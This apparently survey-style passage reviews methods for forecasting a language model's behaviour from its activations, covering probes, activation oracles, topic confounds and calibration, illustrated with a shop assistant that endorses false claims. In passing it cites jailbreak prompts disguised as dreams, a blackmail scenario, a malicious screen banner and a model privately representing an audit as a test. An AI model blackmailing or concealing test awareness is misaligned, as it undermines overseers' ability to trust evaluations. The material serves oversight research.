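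The target model's own activations still reduce the MLP's unexplained variation by about 26% for Qwen3.5 and 15% for Gemma 4. Some of this reduction may come from a newer model processing the prompt better, and some from information about the target's particular tendencies. These results cannot separate the two, but they show that a high R² alone is not evidence that a metamodel has found something like a plan in the target model.

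The distinction matters most to the shop when it compares configurations of one model. Changing the shop's system prompt would change Qwen2.5's activations, because the prompt is text. But the activations would be identical for two fine-tunes of the assistant, or with and without a steering vector, so a single predictor based on them would give both configurations the same forecast. The shop would have to train a separate predictor for each. It would also still need access to the target model, because training requires activations from its answers.

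The spread of answers was harder to forecast for Gemma 4. The Gaussian's variance forecasts were almost uncorrelated with the observed variance, and the flow's correlations were only 0.34 to 0.37. This was true even with Gemma's own activations, so the good variance rankings for Qwen3.5 may not hold for other models.

### Asking a decoder written questions

With a decoder, the shop could ask, "Will the assistant invent a discount code?" instead of training a detector. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced a way to train a language model to answer such questions about another model's activations.

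Each training example starts with an instruction and an ordinary user message. In one example, the instruction is to convey triumphant hubris, and the user is hesitant about setting ambitious goals. OpenAI's o1-preview then writes questions and answers about how the model will behave, such as how it will talk about past difficulties (with superiority and ease). The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers insert the target's activations into the decoder's input, followed by the question, and fine-tune it to produce o1-preview's answer. They often withhold the instruction's activations, because the decoder could simply read the instruction from them. The activations of the user's message still contain some information about the instruction.

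The training answers therefore describe what an instruction implies, and nobody measured how often the target model followed it. If the model ignores an instruction half the time, these answers don't train the decoder to predict that.

In the version published in 2026, Pan and colleagues tested whether the decoder could identify a persona that a hidden system prompt had given to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The decoder received only activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 then matched the decoder's answers to a list of 25 candidates. This method was more accurate than giving GPT-4 the full conversation, by 2.7 percentage points on a varied list of personas and 18.7 points on a list of scientists. Accuracy rose with model size, from 12% on the scientists for a model with 1 billion parameters to 92% for one with 8 billion.

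This is good evidence that a decoder can recover part of a configuration from activations. But the shop already knows its system prompt and wants to know how the model will behave under it. Pan and colleagues suggest asking the decoder whether a model will be sycophantic in future answers, but their two reading tests, which cover personas and facts about a subject, don't compare the decoder's answers with sampled rates. They also acknowledge that the decoder may produce made-up answers.

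### Stronger decoders and their errors

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples, adding yes-or-no questions and an unlabeled task of predicting the text just before or after the given activations. The decoders could read fine-tuned models even though their training included no activations from such models, which is encouraging for held-out configurations. On models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, a decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

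A decoder can also succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and guessing from the text, a shortcut called text inversion. It would then be no better than another language model reading the prompt. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a name. The oracles were usually wrong, but they answered questions about the person correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They must have extracted some information that came from the fine-tuning, because the answers were not in the text.

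*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test closer to forecasting behavior. Their system reduces each token's activation to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768 and passes only those to the decoder. They used prompts that trick Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into giving dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about, based on activations from before the answer. When the prompts disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time. Every other method tested, including a LatentQA decoder, did so less than 30% of the time.

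But Huang and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced a harmful answer within ten attempts. The test therefore has no harmless cases and cannot measure false alarms. A prompt could also qualify whether one in ten of its answers was harmful or nearly all of them were. And a decoder could mention the harmful action because the request was about it, without any information about whether the model would comply.

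Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the LatentQA data encourage vague or invented answers, because the activations often don't contain the information needed to answer the questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that could plausibly be answered from the first part's activations. This makes the training more like forecasting. Together with other improvements, the change raised the chance-adjusted score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435.

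They also explain why an earlier evaluation had found oracles almost useless for detecting sycophancy. On a test using activations from a model's reasoning, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, because it usually answered "No". When they ranked cases by the relative probability of "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. The shop should therefore score cases by those probabilities and ignore the oracle's literal answer. If the shop already knows which behavior it cares about, though, a probe may be the better choice. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on specific tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

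An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help decide which of its answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles to name secret words and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and none of the oracles' ratings usefully separated right answers from wrong ones. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65% and gave far more informative confidence estimates.

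Even when this confidence is well calibrated, it doesn't measure how often a behavior occurs. An oracle could assign 90% confidence to the claim that the assistant sometimes invents codes when the assistant does so in 1% of answers. Converting the oracle's score to a rate would require sampled answers, as with a trait direction. A "No" can also be misleading, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

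All these decoders require someone to think of a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that works without one. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it needs no written questions or labels. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

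Such a description might be the shop's first sign that the assistant is about to offer a discount nobody authorized. The shop would learn from it what to look for in its stored answers, but not how often the assistant makes such offers.

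## Checking that a forecast tracks behavior and not the topic of the prompt

A prompt's activations contain a lot of information about its subject. If a behavior is more common with some subjects than others, a probe can score well by detecting only the subject.

Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant endorses false claims mostly when customers ask for refunds. The shop tests a probe on 600 messages that each contain a false claim, using one answer per message.

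| Type of message | Messages | Rate | Answers that endorse the claim | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 120 |
| Anything else | 400 | 0.05 | 20 | 380 |

Suppose the probe detects only whether a message is a refund request. If the shop picks one endorsing answer and one other answer at random, the probe gives the endorsing one a higher score 61% of the time and the same score 34% of the time. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.78, which is similar to several published results for real probes. But this probe gives calm and angry refund requests the same score. Its forecast would also stay the same if the shop replaced "keep customers happy" with "correct mistakes politely" and the true rate fell to 2%.

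Six checks can expose the problem, and most of them need only data that the shop already has.

### Text-only baselines and the majority rate

A team should first train a predictor on only the text of the messages, with the same labels and test set as the activation probe. If the probe does no better, there is no reason to read activations, because a text classifier takes less compute and works without access to the model's internals. The activations may still contain information that the probe failed to extract.

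Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets as the training data, but a simple classifier that counted short word sequences usually exceeded 95%. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, the probes recognized only 0% to 43% of them.

A probe's lead over a text baseline can also depend on the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts use the same alarming words ("kill a person" and "kill a Python process"). The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text classifier. On prompts from a different benchmark, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier fell to 0.64, so for one of the four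 models the probe's lead was only 0.03.

Tsatsos also found that a threshold that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of those in the second benchmark. Some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed may therefore come from a shift in scores, with the ranking of prompts partly preserved. In both studies, the task was to predict a property of the prompt, which is easier than forecasting behavior. But Lugoloobi and colleagues found that activations also beat word frequencies at predicting a model's success.

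The text baseline should get the same training as the probe. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned language models to forecast, from a reasoning model's finished transcript, how often that model would repeat its answer. These forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same transcripts but not the training. Outperforming even a very capable model that lacks this training therefore doesn't show that a forecast needs activations.

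The majority rate is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. In the refund example, always predicting "no" is right for 500 of 600 answers, or 83%. The refund detector can't improve on this, because even refund requests lead to the behavior less than half the time. A probe whose yes-or-no predictions don't beat the majority rate may still rank messages usefully. The shop could use a lower threshold to choose messages for human review, but it would then need to report how many false alarms it gets.

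### Results within one topic

The refund detector has an AUROC of 0.5 on refund requests alone and 0.5 on the other messages alone. If a real probe's AUROC falls to about 0.5 within every topic, the probe has learned only the average rate of the behavior in each topic.

A moderate fall in the score within a topic is normal, because rates usually vary less there than across all messages. The shop can measure how much of the score comes from topic by shuffling the training labels among messages of the same topic and training a second probe on them. The second probe can learn only each topic's average. If it scores as well as the original, the original has probably learned only those averages too.

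An even stricter test is to hold the whole prompt fixed. Kortukov and colleagues took their training and test prompts from the same dataset, so topic could explain some of their forecasts' accuracy. But their probes also ranked ten continuations of a single prompt, and topic can't explain that ranking because all ten shared the same prompt.

### Held-out configurations

To compare system prompts, the shop needs a probe whose forecasts change when the configuration changes and the messages do not. It could write 20 system prompts, sample answers to the same 200 messages under each, train the probe on 15 of the system prompts and test it on the other five. Paraphrases of one system prompt should all be on the same side of the split. For two held-out system prompts c₁ and c₂ and a message x, the shop then compares the forecast difference with the sampled one:

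p̂(c₁, x) − p̂(c₂, x)  and  p(c₁, x) − p(c₂, x)

A refund detector forecasts a difference of zero for every message, however high its AUROC. With very few held-out system prompts, the test would be too easy to pass by chance. A random ranking orders three system prompts correctly one time in six, and orders five correctly one time in 120.

A probe that fails this check may still rank messages under the configurations it was trained on, but it can't help the shop choose a new configuration.

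The test works only if behavior differs between the configurations. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, without retraining, to two later versions of each: a chat model and a model trained on another model's reasoning. Their AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. This suggests that a probe can be reused after an update, but a topic detector could have passed too, because the labels described the prompts and were identical for every model.

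Kwon and colleagues came closer to the test the shop needs. They scored 18 system prompts on the same questions, so the questions' topics could not produce the ranking. They used the sampled rates only to choose the layer. Comparing each system prompt with the original inoculation prompt question by question gave a similar result. The system prompts have topics of their own, such as bad advice, but these are unlikely to explain the whole ranking, because text similarity predicted it less well.

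### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two prompts that differ only in what causes the behavior. Both could be messages about a blender that mention 60 days, one tentative and one angrily insistent. The shop would sample answers to confirm that the behavior's rate differs, say 0.05 for the tentative message and 0.60 for the insistent one, and then check that the forecast is also higher for the insistent one. It should also try changes that don't affect the rate, such as replacing the blender with a toaster, and check that the forecast barely changes.

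The probe has missed the cause if its forecast doesn't change with the insistence, even if its forecasts are accurate on average. If the forecast changes as much with the toaster as with the insistence, the probe is responding to irrelevant details.

*CG-Probes* (2026) reports success with probes that grade patients' medical queries. In pairs of queries on the same topic, changing the grade moved the probe's score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing did for one property and 6.2 times as much for another.

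Wang and colleagues' probes failed a similar test. The researchers replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. After the researchers reworded requests from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

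*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a similar failure in an agent that operates a computer. A probe separated clean screens from those showing a malicious banner, with an AUROC of 0.998. But a meaningless scrambled banner could be detected just as well, and the probe could not reliably distinguish it from the malicious one. A deployer who saw only the first result might have believed the probe detected attacks.

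If a minimal pair counts as correct only when both members are right, the chance level depends on how the probe guesses. A probe that guesses at random for each prompt gets both right 25% of the time, but one that guesses while always giving the two members different answers gets both right 50% of the time. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) therefore scored the members separately, so that guessing gives 50% either way. The study tested whether a model's activations show which unchosen routes would have continued. In matched pairs, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

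### Unrelated directions

The last check is to build other directions by the same method, using labels unrelated to the behavior, such as whether a message mentions a color. If these directions predict the behavior's rate nearly as well as the probe does, the probe's score reflects the test set or the search procedure more than the behavior.

Noël ran a version of this check on published directions for detecting whether a model recognizes a test. Each direction was an average of differences between paired prompts, and Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference so the average lost its consistent meaning. The published scoring rule keeps the best layer and ignores the direction's sign, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero. The randomized directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Word counts alone separated the two classes of test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993,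 so any direction that reflected the prompts' format could have done well.

### Three methods that failed as forecasts

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested whether three methods could identify a harmful action before the model took it. Each method used a different model, and each failed at least one check of the kind described above.

The first was a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from its base model with an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers then tested it on 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe course of action already begun in the text. The direction's score stayed below the threshold in all of them, and also at 143 points just before the assistant's turn. A lower threshold might have caught some of the 342 cases, but the researchers would then have had to check how many harmless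 cases it flagged. At the threshold they used, the direction distinguished the two models but did not predict what the model was about to do. Similarly, a probe that perfectly separates the shop's two system prompts may detect only their wording.

The second method applied probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of unsafe text that the researchers had placed at the start of the model's answer. The probes identified the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behavior reached only 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common outcome. Training on one domain and testing on another showed no benefit in five of six combinations. The refund detector's AUROC of 0.78 shows that topic alone can produce a score close to 0.801. The accuracy gain means the probe had learned something useful, but most of it did not carry over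 to other domains.

The third method used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could use its tools for blackmail. The projections onto these directions made sense as descriptions of the text. The researchers then compared two versions of the scenario with the same beginning. The activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed, as they had to be, because activations can't reflect later text. The researchers also added the emotion directions to the activations to change the model's behavior. Comparing the effects with those of directions for cats, weather, sports and geography weakened the evidence for an effect specific to emotions.

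Nobody tried all three methods on all three models, so a method that failed on one model might work on another. The first two tests also used text that already contained unsafe material, unlike a customer's ordinary message to the shop. Still, the results show that perfect separation, a sensible interpretation or an effect on behavior does not guarantee a reliable forecast. Some forecasts for agents do pass demanding checks, including those in *Goal-Drift Probes*, which predicted failure three steps ahead and kept working on new types of task.

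### Better predictions without new information

Even if the shop's probe passes the checks and beats the text baseline, that result alone doesn't show that the activations add information that the text lacks.

For a single model, the prompt determines the activations, so they add no new information. But they may present the prompt's information in a form that a small predictor can use.

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example that the shop could adapt. Suppose calm, neutral and angry messages are equally common and have tone scores of −1, 0 and 1. The assistant endorses the claim 73% of the time for calm and angry messages and 50% of the time for neutral ones. Given only the tone score, a logistic probe can do no better than forecast 65% for every message, because the rate rises equally in both directions from neutral.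 If the probe is also given the square of the tone score, it can forecast every rate exactly. But the square adds no new information, because it can be calculated from the tone score.

Liang and colleagues also audited a problem that arises in training, using vision transformers, which are image models similar in design to language models. Some of these models compute routing signals that control how they combine or use their internal parts. Earlier studies had found that probes often predict a model's errors better from these signals and its confidence together than from its confidence alone.

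To create a test with a known answer, the researchers kept the real confidence and routing values but replaced the labels for whether the model was correct. They drew the new labels at random from probabilities that depended only on confidence, so routing could not add information. They trained two small neural networks of the same size, one on confidence and routing, the other on confidence with zeros in place of routing. The network with routing appeared to do better in 308 of 600 tests, or 51.3%. Linear probes showed no false gains.

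The cause was the rule for choosing which stage of training to keep. The software chose the stage with the best accuracy on validation data, while the researchers compared the finished probes by log loss and another measure of how good the probabilities were. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as "yes" when accuracy is calculated, so this rule can select a network whose probabilities are still poor. To isolate the effect, the researchers trained each network for 100 passes through the data and applied both selection rules to the same runs.

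| Selection rule | Average pass kept, without routing | Average pass kept, with routing | False gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 18 | 37 | 50 of 120 |
| Lowest log loss | 56 | 42 | 0 of 120 |

Selecting by accuracy kept a version of the baseline network from too early in training, which made the network with routing look better. Replacing the routing signals with random noise also produced false gains in 80 of 120 tests with a second implementation. When the researchers used log loss both to stop training and to select the network, all 528 false gains in the full set of 1,920 neural-network tests disappeared.

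However, the repaired comparison was not sensitive. When the researchers added a small real signal to the routing values, the comparison detected it in none of 20 trials in either of two settings. A conditional permutation test detected it in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test reassigns the routing signals among images while approximately preserving their relationship to the model's outputs, then checks whether the real assignment predicts errors unusually well. Finding no gain with the repaired comparison is therefore weak evidence that the routing signals contain nothing extra.

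The audit covered only image classification, so the 51.3% does not estimate how often language-model studies go wrong. But the same mistake can occur whenever someone compares two neural networks trained on different inputs. The shop can reduce the risk by using log loss to select both predictors and by checking that random numbers in place of the activations give no improvement. If its probe still forecasts better on new messages, the shop has enough reason to use it. To claim that the activations contain something absent from the text baseline's input, the shop would also need a test like the conditional one.

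### Probes designed to transfer

A probe that fails on new topics may rely on the wrong features even though the activations contain better ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) supports this view. When a probe trained on one set of deception data was restricted to 8 to 15 components of the activations, it nearly matched a probe trained on the target data. But the search for those components used labels from the target data, which the shop would not have for an unfamiliar topic.

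In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose components without such labels. For sycophancy, they had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a people-pleaser, as five others, such as a critic and a skeptic, and as a default assistant. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and found the three directions along which the characters varied most. The probes then used only an answer's position along these three directions instead of its full activation. These directions are meant to reflect a manner of answering that stays similar across topics.

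Across five sycophancy and five deception datasets, this improved most results where the training and test data came from different datasets. Some results within a single dataset got worse, which makes sense if the original probes had relied on features specific to that dataset. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and the three directions helped most with transfer between groups.

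The evidence is limited. The researchers tested only two small models, and their sycophancy test sets had between 22 and 40 answers. With 40 answers, half of them sycophantic, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so many of the differences between probes could be due to chance. The probes also read the tokens of finished answers, so they detect sycophancy only after the model has answered. To forecast sycophancy, the shop would have to apply the directions to activations at the end of the prompt and test the forecasts against sampled rates under new system prompts.

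### When a topic-based forecast is good enough

A forecast that depends only on topic can still be useful. In the example, the refund detector could assign a rate of 0.40 to refund requests and 0.05 to other messages, which gives the correct average of 16.7%. These rates would also help the shop decide which answers to review, since refund requests are a third of the messages but lead to 80% of the endorsed claims.

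These forecasts remain accurate as long as the configuration and the mix of messages stay the same. They also remain accurate if the share of refund requests changes but the rate within each topic does not. For example, if that share doubled to two-thirds, the average forecast would correctly rise to 28.3%. But if a product recall made refund customers angrier and their rate rose to 60%, the forecast for them would stay at 40%.

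A forecaster that only detects whether a prompt is about refunds may therefore be good enough for the shop's routine monitoring under one system prompt. The shop could probably replace the probe with a text classifier, and it should regularly sample some new answers to check that the rate for each topic hasn't changed.

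## Making forecast probabilities match observed frequencies

A probe that responds to the right features can still predict the wrong rate, because some training methods preserve the ranking of prompts but distort the probabilities. For example, engineers often give the two outcomes equal total weight in training when one is much less common. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that this weighting shifts the scale of a probe's outputs, so it treats the outputs as scores rather than probabilities and reports no calibration measure.

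Suppose the kitchen shop trains its probe this way and applies it to ten messages that contain a false claim, in the same mix as before. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p). Since the average rate is 18%, equal weighting multiplies the odds in every forecast by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6.

| Messages | True rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tentative | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 3 plain | 0.30 | 0.66 |
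| 1 angry | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 10 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The forecasts rank the messages correctly, but the shop would expect more than twice as many endorsed claims as it will get. If it sent every message with a forecast above 50% to a human, it would send four of the ten, although only the angry message has a true rate above 50%.

### Measuring the mismatch

To draw a reliability diagram, the evaluator groups rollouts into bins by forecast and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The shop's three points, at (0.19, 0.05), (0.66, 0.30) and (0.87, 0.60), all lie below it because the forecasts were too high.

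Three common measures each reduce the comparison to one number. Let fᵢ be the forecast for rollout i, yᵢ the judge's verdict (1 or 0) and N the number of rollouts. For bin b, let n_b be the number of rollouts, f̄_b the average forecast and ȳ_b the observed frequency.

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ) ]

Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ_b (n_b/N) |f̄_b − ȳ_b|

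Lower is better for all three. The next table gives their expected values for the ten messages, along with AUROC, which measures only ranking.

| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rates | 0.79 | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0 |
| The shop's probe | 0.79 | 0.174 | 0.527 | 0.22 |
| 18% for every message | 0.50 | 0.148 | 0.471 | 0 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it is the same for the probe and a perfect forecast. ECE can be perfect even if the forecast doesn't distinguish between messages, as when every message gets the average rate of 18%. Errors within a bin can also cancel. If half the messages with a forecast of 15% have a true rate of 5% and the other half have a rate of 25%, the bin adds nothing to ECE. With little data, ECE is too high even for a calibrated forecast, because observed rates vary by chance. In a bin of 100 independent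 rollouts with a true rate of 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by 4 percentage points.

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, so forecasting the true rate gives the best expected score. For a message with rate p and forecast f, the expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. Neither measure shows whether a bad score comes from poor ranking or poorly scaled probabilities. The Brier score also looks good for uncommon behaviors, since always forecasting 0 for a behavior with a rate of 1% scores 0.01. Log loss becomes infinite if the behavior occurs even once under that forecast, but calibration in the far tail still needs separate tests.

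Mean absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a message produces the behavior at a true rate of 0.05, and we compare forecasts with the share of ten rollouts that show it. Forecasting 0.05 gives an average error of 0.060, while forecasting 0 gives 0.050, so a forecaster scores better by predicting that the behavior never occurs.

Good calibration over several configurations together can also hide errors in each one. Li and colleagues split a forecast's squared error in a way that exposes this. They varied the evidence a model received for each problem, but the same algebra applies to one message under m system prompts:

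(1/m) Σ_c (f_c − p_c)² = (f̄ − p̄)² + (1/2m²) Σ_c Σ_d [ (f_d − f_c) − (p_d − p_c) ]²

Here f_c and p_c are the forecast and true rate under system prompt c, and f̄ and p̄ are their averages. The last term measures the error in forecasting how the rate changes between system prompts. If the true rate for a message is 10% under one prompt and 30% under another, forecasting 20% for both is right on average, but each forecast is off by 10 points and the pair can't help the shop choose between the prompts.

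### Noise in the sampled labels

Sampled labels are noisy, so even a forecaster who knew every true rate would appear to make errors. The table gives the mean absolute error such a forecaster would show.

| True rate | 10 rollouts | 30 rollouts | 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| 0.30 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
| 0.50 | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.040 |

Label noise accounts for part of the errors of 0.1 to 0.2 that Kortukov and colleagues reported for free-form behaviors, mostly using labels from ten continuations. Because variances add, the noise has to be subtracted from the squared error rather than the absolute error. If errors followed a bell curve and every true rate were 50%, a measured error of 0.15 would mean an actual error of about 0.08. If every true rate were 5%, the actual error would be about 0.14. The published results probably need only a modest adjustment,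 because many of the prompts gave the same outcome every time, and rates of exactly 0 or 1 produce no noise. The errors of 0.2 to 0.3 on multiple-choice questions must be mostly real, since even at a true rate of 50% a measured error of 0.25 would only fall to about 0.22.

Researchers can estimate sampling noise from the labels themselves. For a share p̂ from K rollouts, p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the sampling variance. Li and colleagues averaged this estimate over their test sets and got 0.003 to 0.008, while their estimator's squared error was about 0.09 to 0.11. Ten answers per case were therefore enough to show that most of the error came from the estimator rather than from noise in the labels. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also subtracted sampling noise from a probe's error. Averaging more probe readings per question helped little, which suggests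 that most of the remaining error was bias.

Studies also differ in whether they calculate the Brier score against single rollouts or against the share of rollouts that show the behavior. For the ten messages, a perfect forecast scores 0.116 against single rollouts but 0.012 against shares from ten rollouts. Published Brier scores are comparable only if the studies used the same kind of label.

### Correcting the scale

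The usual repair keeps the probe and adds a small function that converts its forecasts to better ones. A logistic correction, often called Platt scaling, has two parameters:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = α + β log(f / (1 − f))

The intercept α raises or lowers all the forecasts, and the slope β spreads them out or pulls them together. The shop's badly scaled probe needs only an intercept of −log(4.6), or about −1.5, with a slope of 1.

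An isotonic correction requires only that the corrected probability never fall as the original forecast rises. It starts from the observed frequency at each forecast level and averages the frequencies of neighboring levels that are in the wrong order. For example, if four equally large groups with rising forecasts have frequencies of 4%, 12%, 9% and 35%, the middle two both become 10.5%. The method needs more data than corrections that assume a particular curve shape, and if the behavior never occurred in the lowest group, that group's corrected forecast will be exactly 0.

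To apply a correction to a new configuration, the shop could proceed as follows.

1. Leave the probe unchanged, and sample and judge one rollout for each of 1,000 representative messages under the new configuration.
2. Divide the messages at random into two halves.
3. Fit a logistic correction on the first half. If there are only a few dozen hits, fit the intercept alone. Save isotonic correction for larger samples.
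4. On the second half, draw a reliability diagram and compare the log loss of the corrected forecasts with that of the uncorrected ones and of a constant forecast.
5. Redraw the messages at random with replacement many times, refit the correction each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used a similar design in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They found that raw scores from probes predicting the correctness of medical answers were severely miscalibrated, and they tested both kinds of correction on data not used for fitting.

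Recalibrating forecasts can remove a large error, but it can't improve their ranking. Li and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probability a model gave to having enough information to answer. For Kimi K2.6 on hospital diagnoses, the squared error fell from 0.219 to 0.124, while AUROC stayed at 0.686. Fine-tuning the model for the task reduced the error further, to 0.105, and raised AUROC to 0.844.

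### When the base rate changes

A correction fitted under one configuration can fail under another. Suppose the shop has corrected its probe for the "keep customers happy" prompt and then switches to "be polite, but correct mistakes". For every message, the new prompt divides the odds that the model endorses a claim by four, but the probe's forecasts stay the same.

| Messages | Old correction | True rate under the new prompt |
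|---|---|---|
| 6 tentative | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| 3 plain | 0.30 | 0.097 |
| 1 angry | 0.60 | 0.273 |
| Average of all 10 | 0.18 | 0.064 |

With the old correction, the average forecast is now almost three times the observed frequency. Lowering the intercept by log 4, or about 1.4, makes every forecast right again. The shop can find this value by adjusting the intercept until the average forecast matches the observed frequency in fresh rollouts.

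A textbook shortcut calculates the shift from the two base rates alone. It multiplies each forecast's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it for a classifier of unsafe content when the share of unsafe content rises from 20% to 35%, which gives a ratio of about 2.2. The shortcut assumes that the share of positive cases has changed but that positive and negative cases each look the same as before. That assumption doesn't hold here, because the shop kept the same messages and changed how the assistant answers them. Using the shortcut with base rates of 18% and 6.4% would give an average forecast of 7.7%, which is a fifth too high.

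Fresh rollouts also leave some uncertainty. With one rollout for each of 500 messages, the shop would see about 32 endorsed claims. The 95% interval for the intercept would extend about 0.38 on either side of the estimate. The forecast for angry messages would be 27%, and the uncertainty in the intercept would give it an interval from 20% to 35%.

Adjusting the intercept alone is enough only if the new prompt changes the odds by the same factor for every message. Suppose it reduced the rate to 1% for tentative messages and 10% for plain ones, but left angry messages at 60%. The best intercept would give the correct average of 9.6% but would forecast only 38% for angry messages. Also fitting the slope would help, because the rates are now further apart. If the new prompt changed the order of the messages' rates, neither correction could put the forecasts in the right order.

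Updates to a model's weights can cause the same problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 cases. In the worst one, a probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although its ranking of inputs barely changed.

### Success probes in ten languages

In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a large shift in base rates. They translated 3,000 math problems from English into nine languages and sampled five answers to each version from eight model configurations. They trained ridge probes to predict success rates from activations at the last prompt token. Qwen3-4B answered correctly 71.6% of the time in English but only 14.5% in Swahili.

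The table gives averages over the eight configurations and the nine languages other than English.

| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 English prompts | 0.697 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 210 prompts in each of ten languages | 0.724 | 0.154 | 0.038 |
| 2,100 prompts in the test language | 0.746 | 0.149 | 0.032 |

The English-trained probes kept most of their ability to rank problems in other languages, but their calibration error was three times that of probes trained in the test language. The same forecast corresponded to different success frequencies in different languages. Calibration transferred best for gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, with an expected calibration error of 0.053, and worst for Qwen3-1.7B, with an error of 0.129.

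Including 210 prompts in each language removed most of the excess error without increasing the total amount of training data. These probes also learned from 1,890 prompts in other languages, so 210 prompts might not be enough by themselves. The researchers did not test smaller amounts. Some of the remaining error of 0.038 must be noise, because with only 450 test problems per language, even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an ECE of roughly 0.02.

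Correcting the English-trained probes helped less than training on several languages. In a second experiment, Paganelli and colleagues used Qwen3-4B's activations to predict the success of all eight configurations. They fitted one logistic correction per configuration, using validation problems from all nine languages together. The correction lowered the average ECE from 0.128 to 0.084, compared with 0.040 for probes trained on all ten languages. For Qwen3.5-4B, the correction raised the average ECE slightly, from 0.133 to 0.141. A likely reason is that a single correction can't lower the forecasts for Swahili without also changing those for French. A separate intercept for each language might have worked better, but Paganelli and colleagues didn't test this.

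For gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning, the correction reduced log loss from 2.11 to 0.58 but the Brier score only from 0.232 to 0.196. Log loss fell more sharply because the uncorrected ridge forecasts could be exactly 0 or 1, and log loss penalizes wrong forecasts of that kind much more heavily than the Brier score does.

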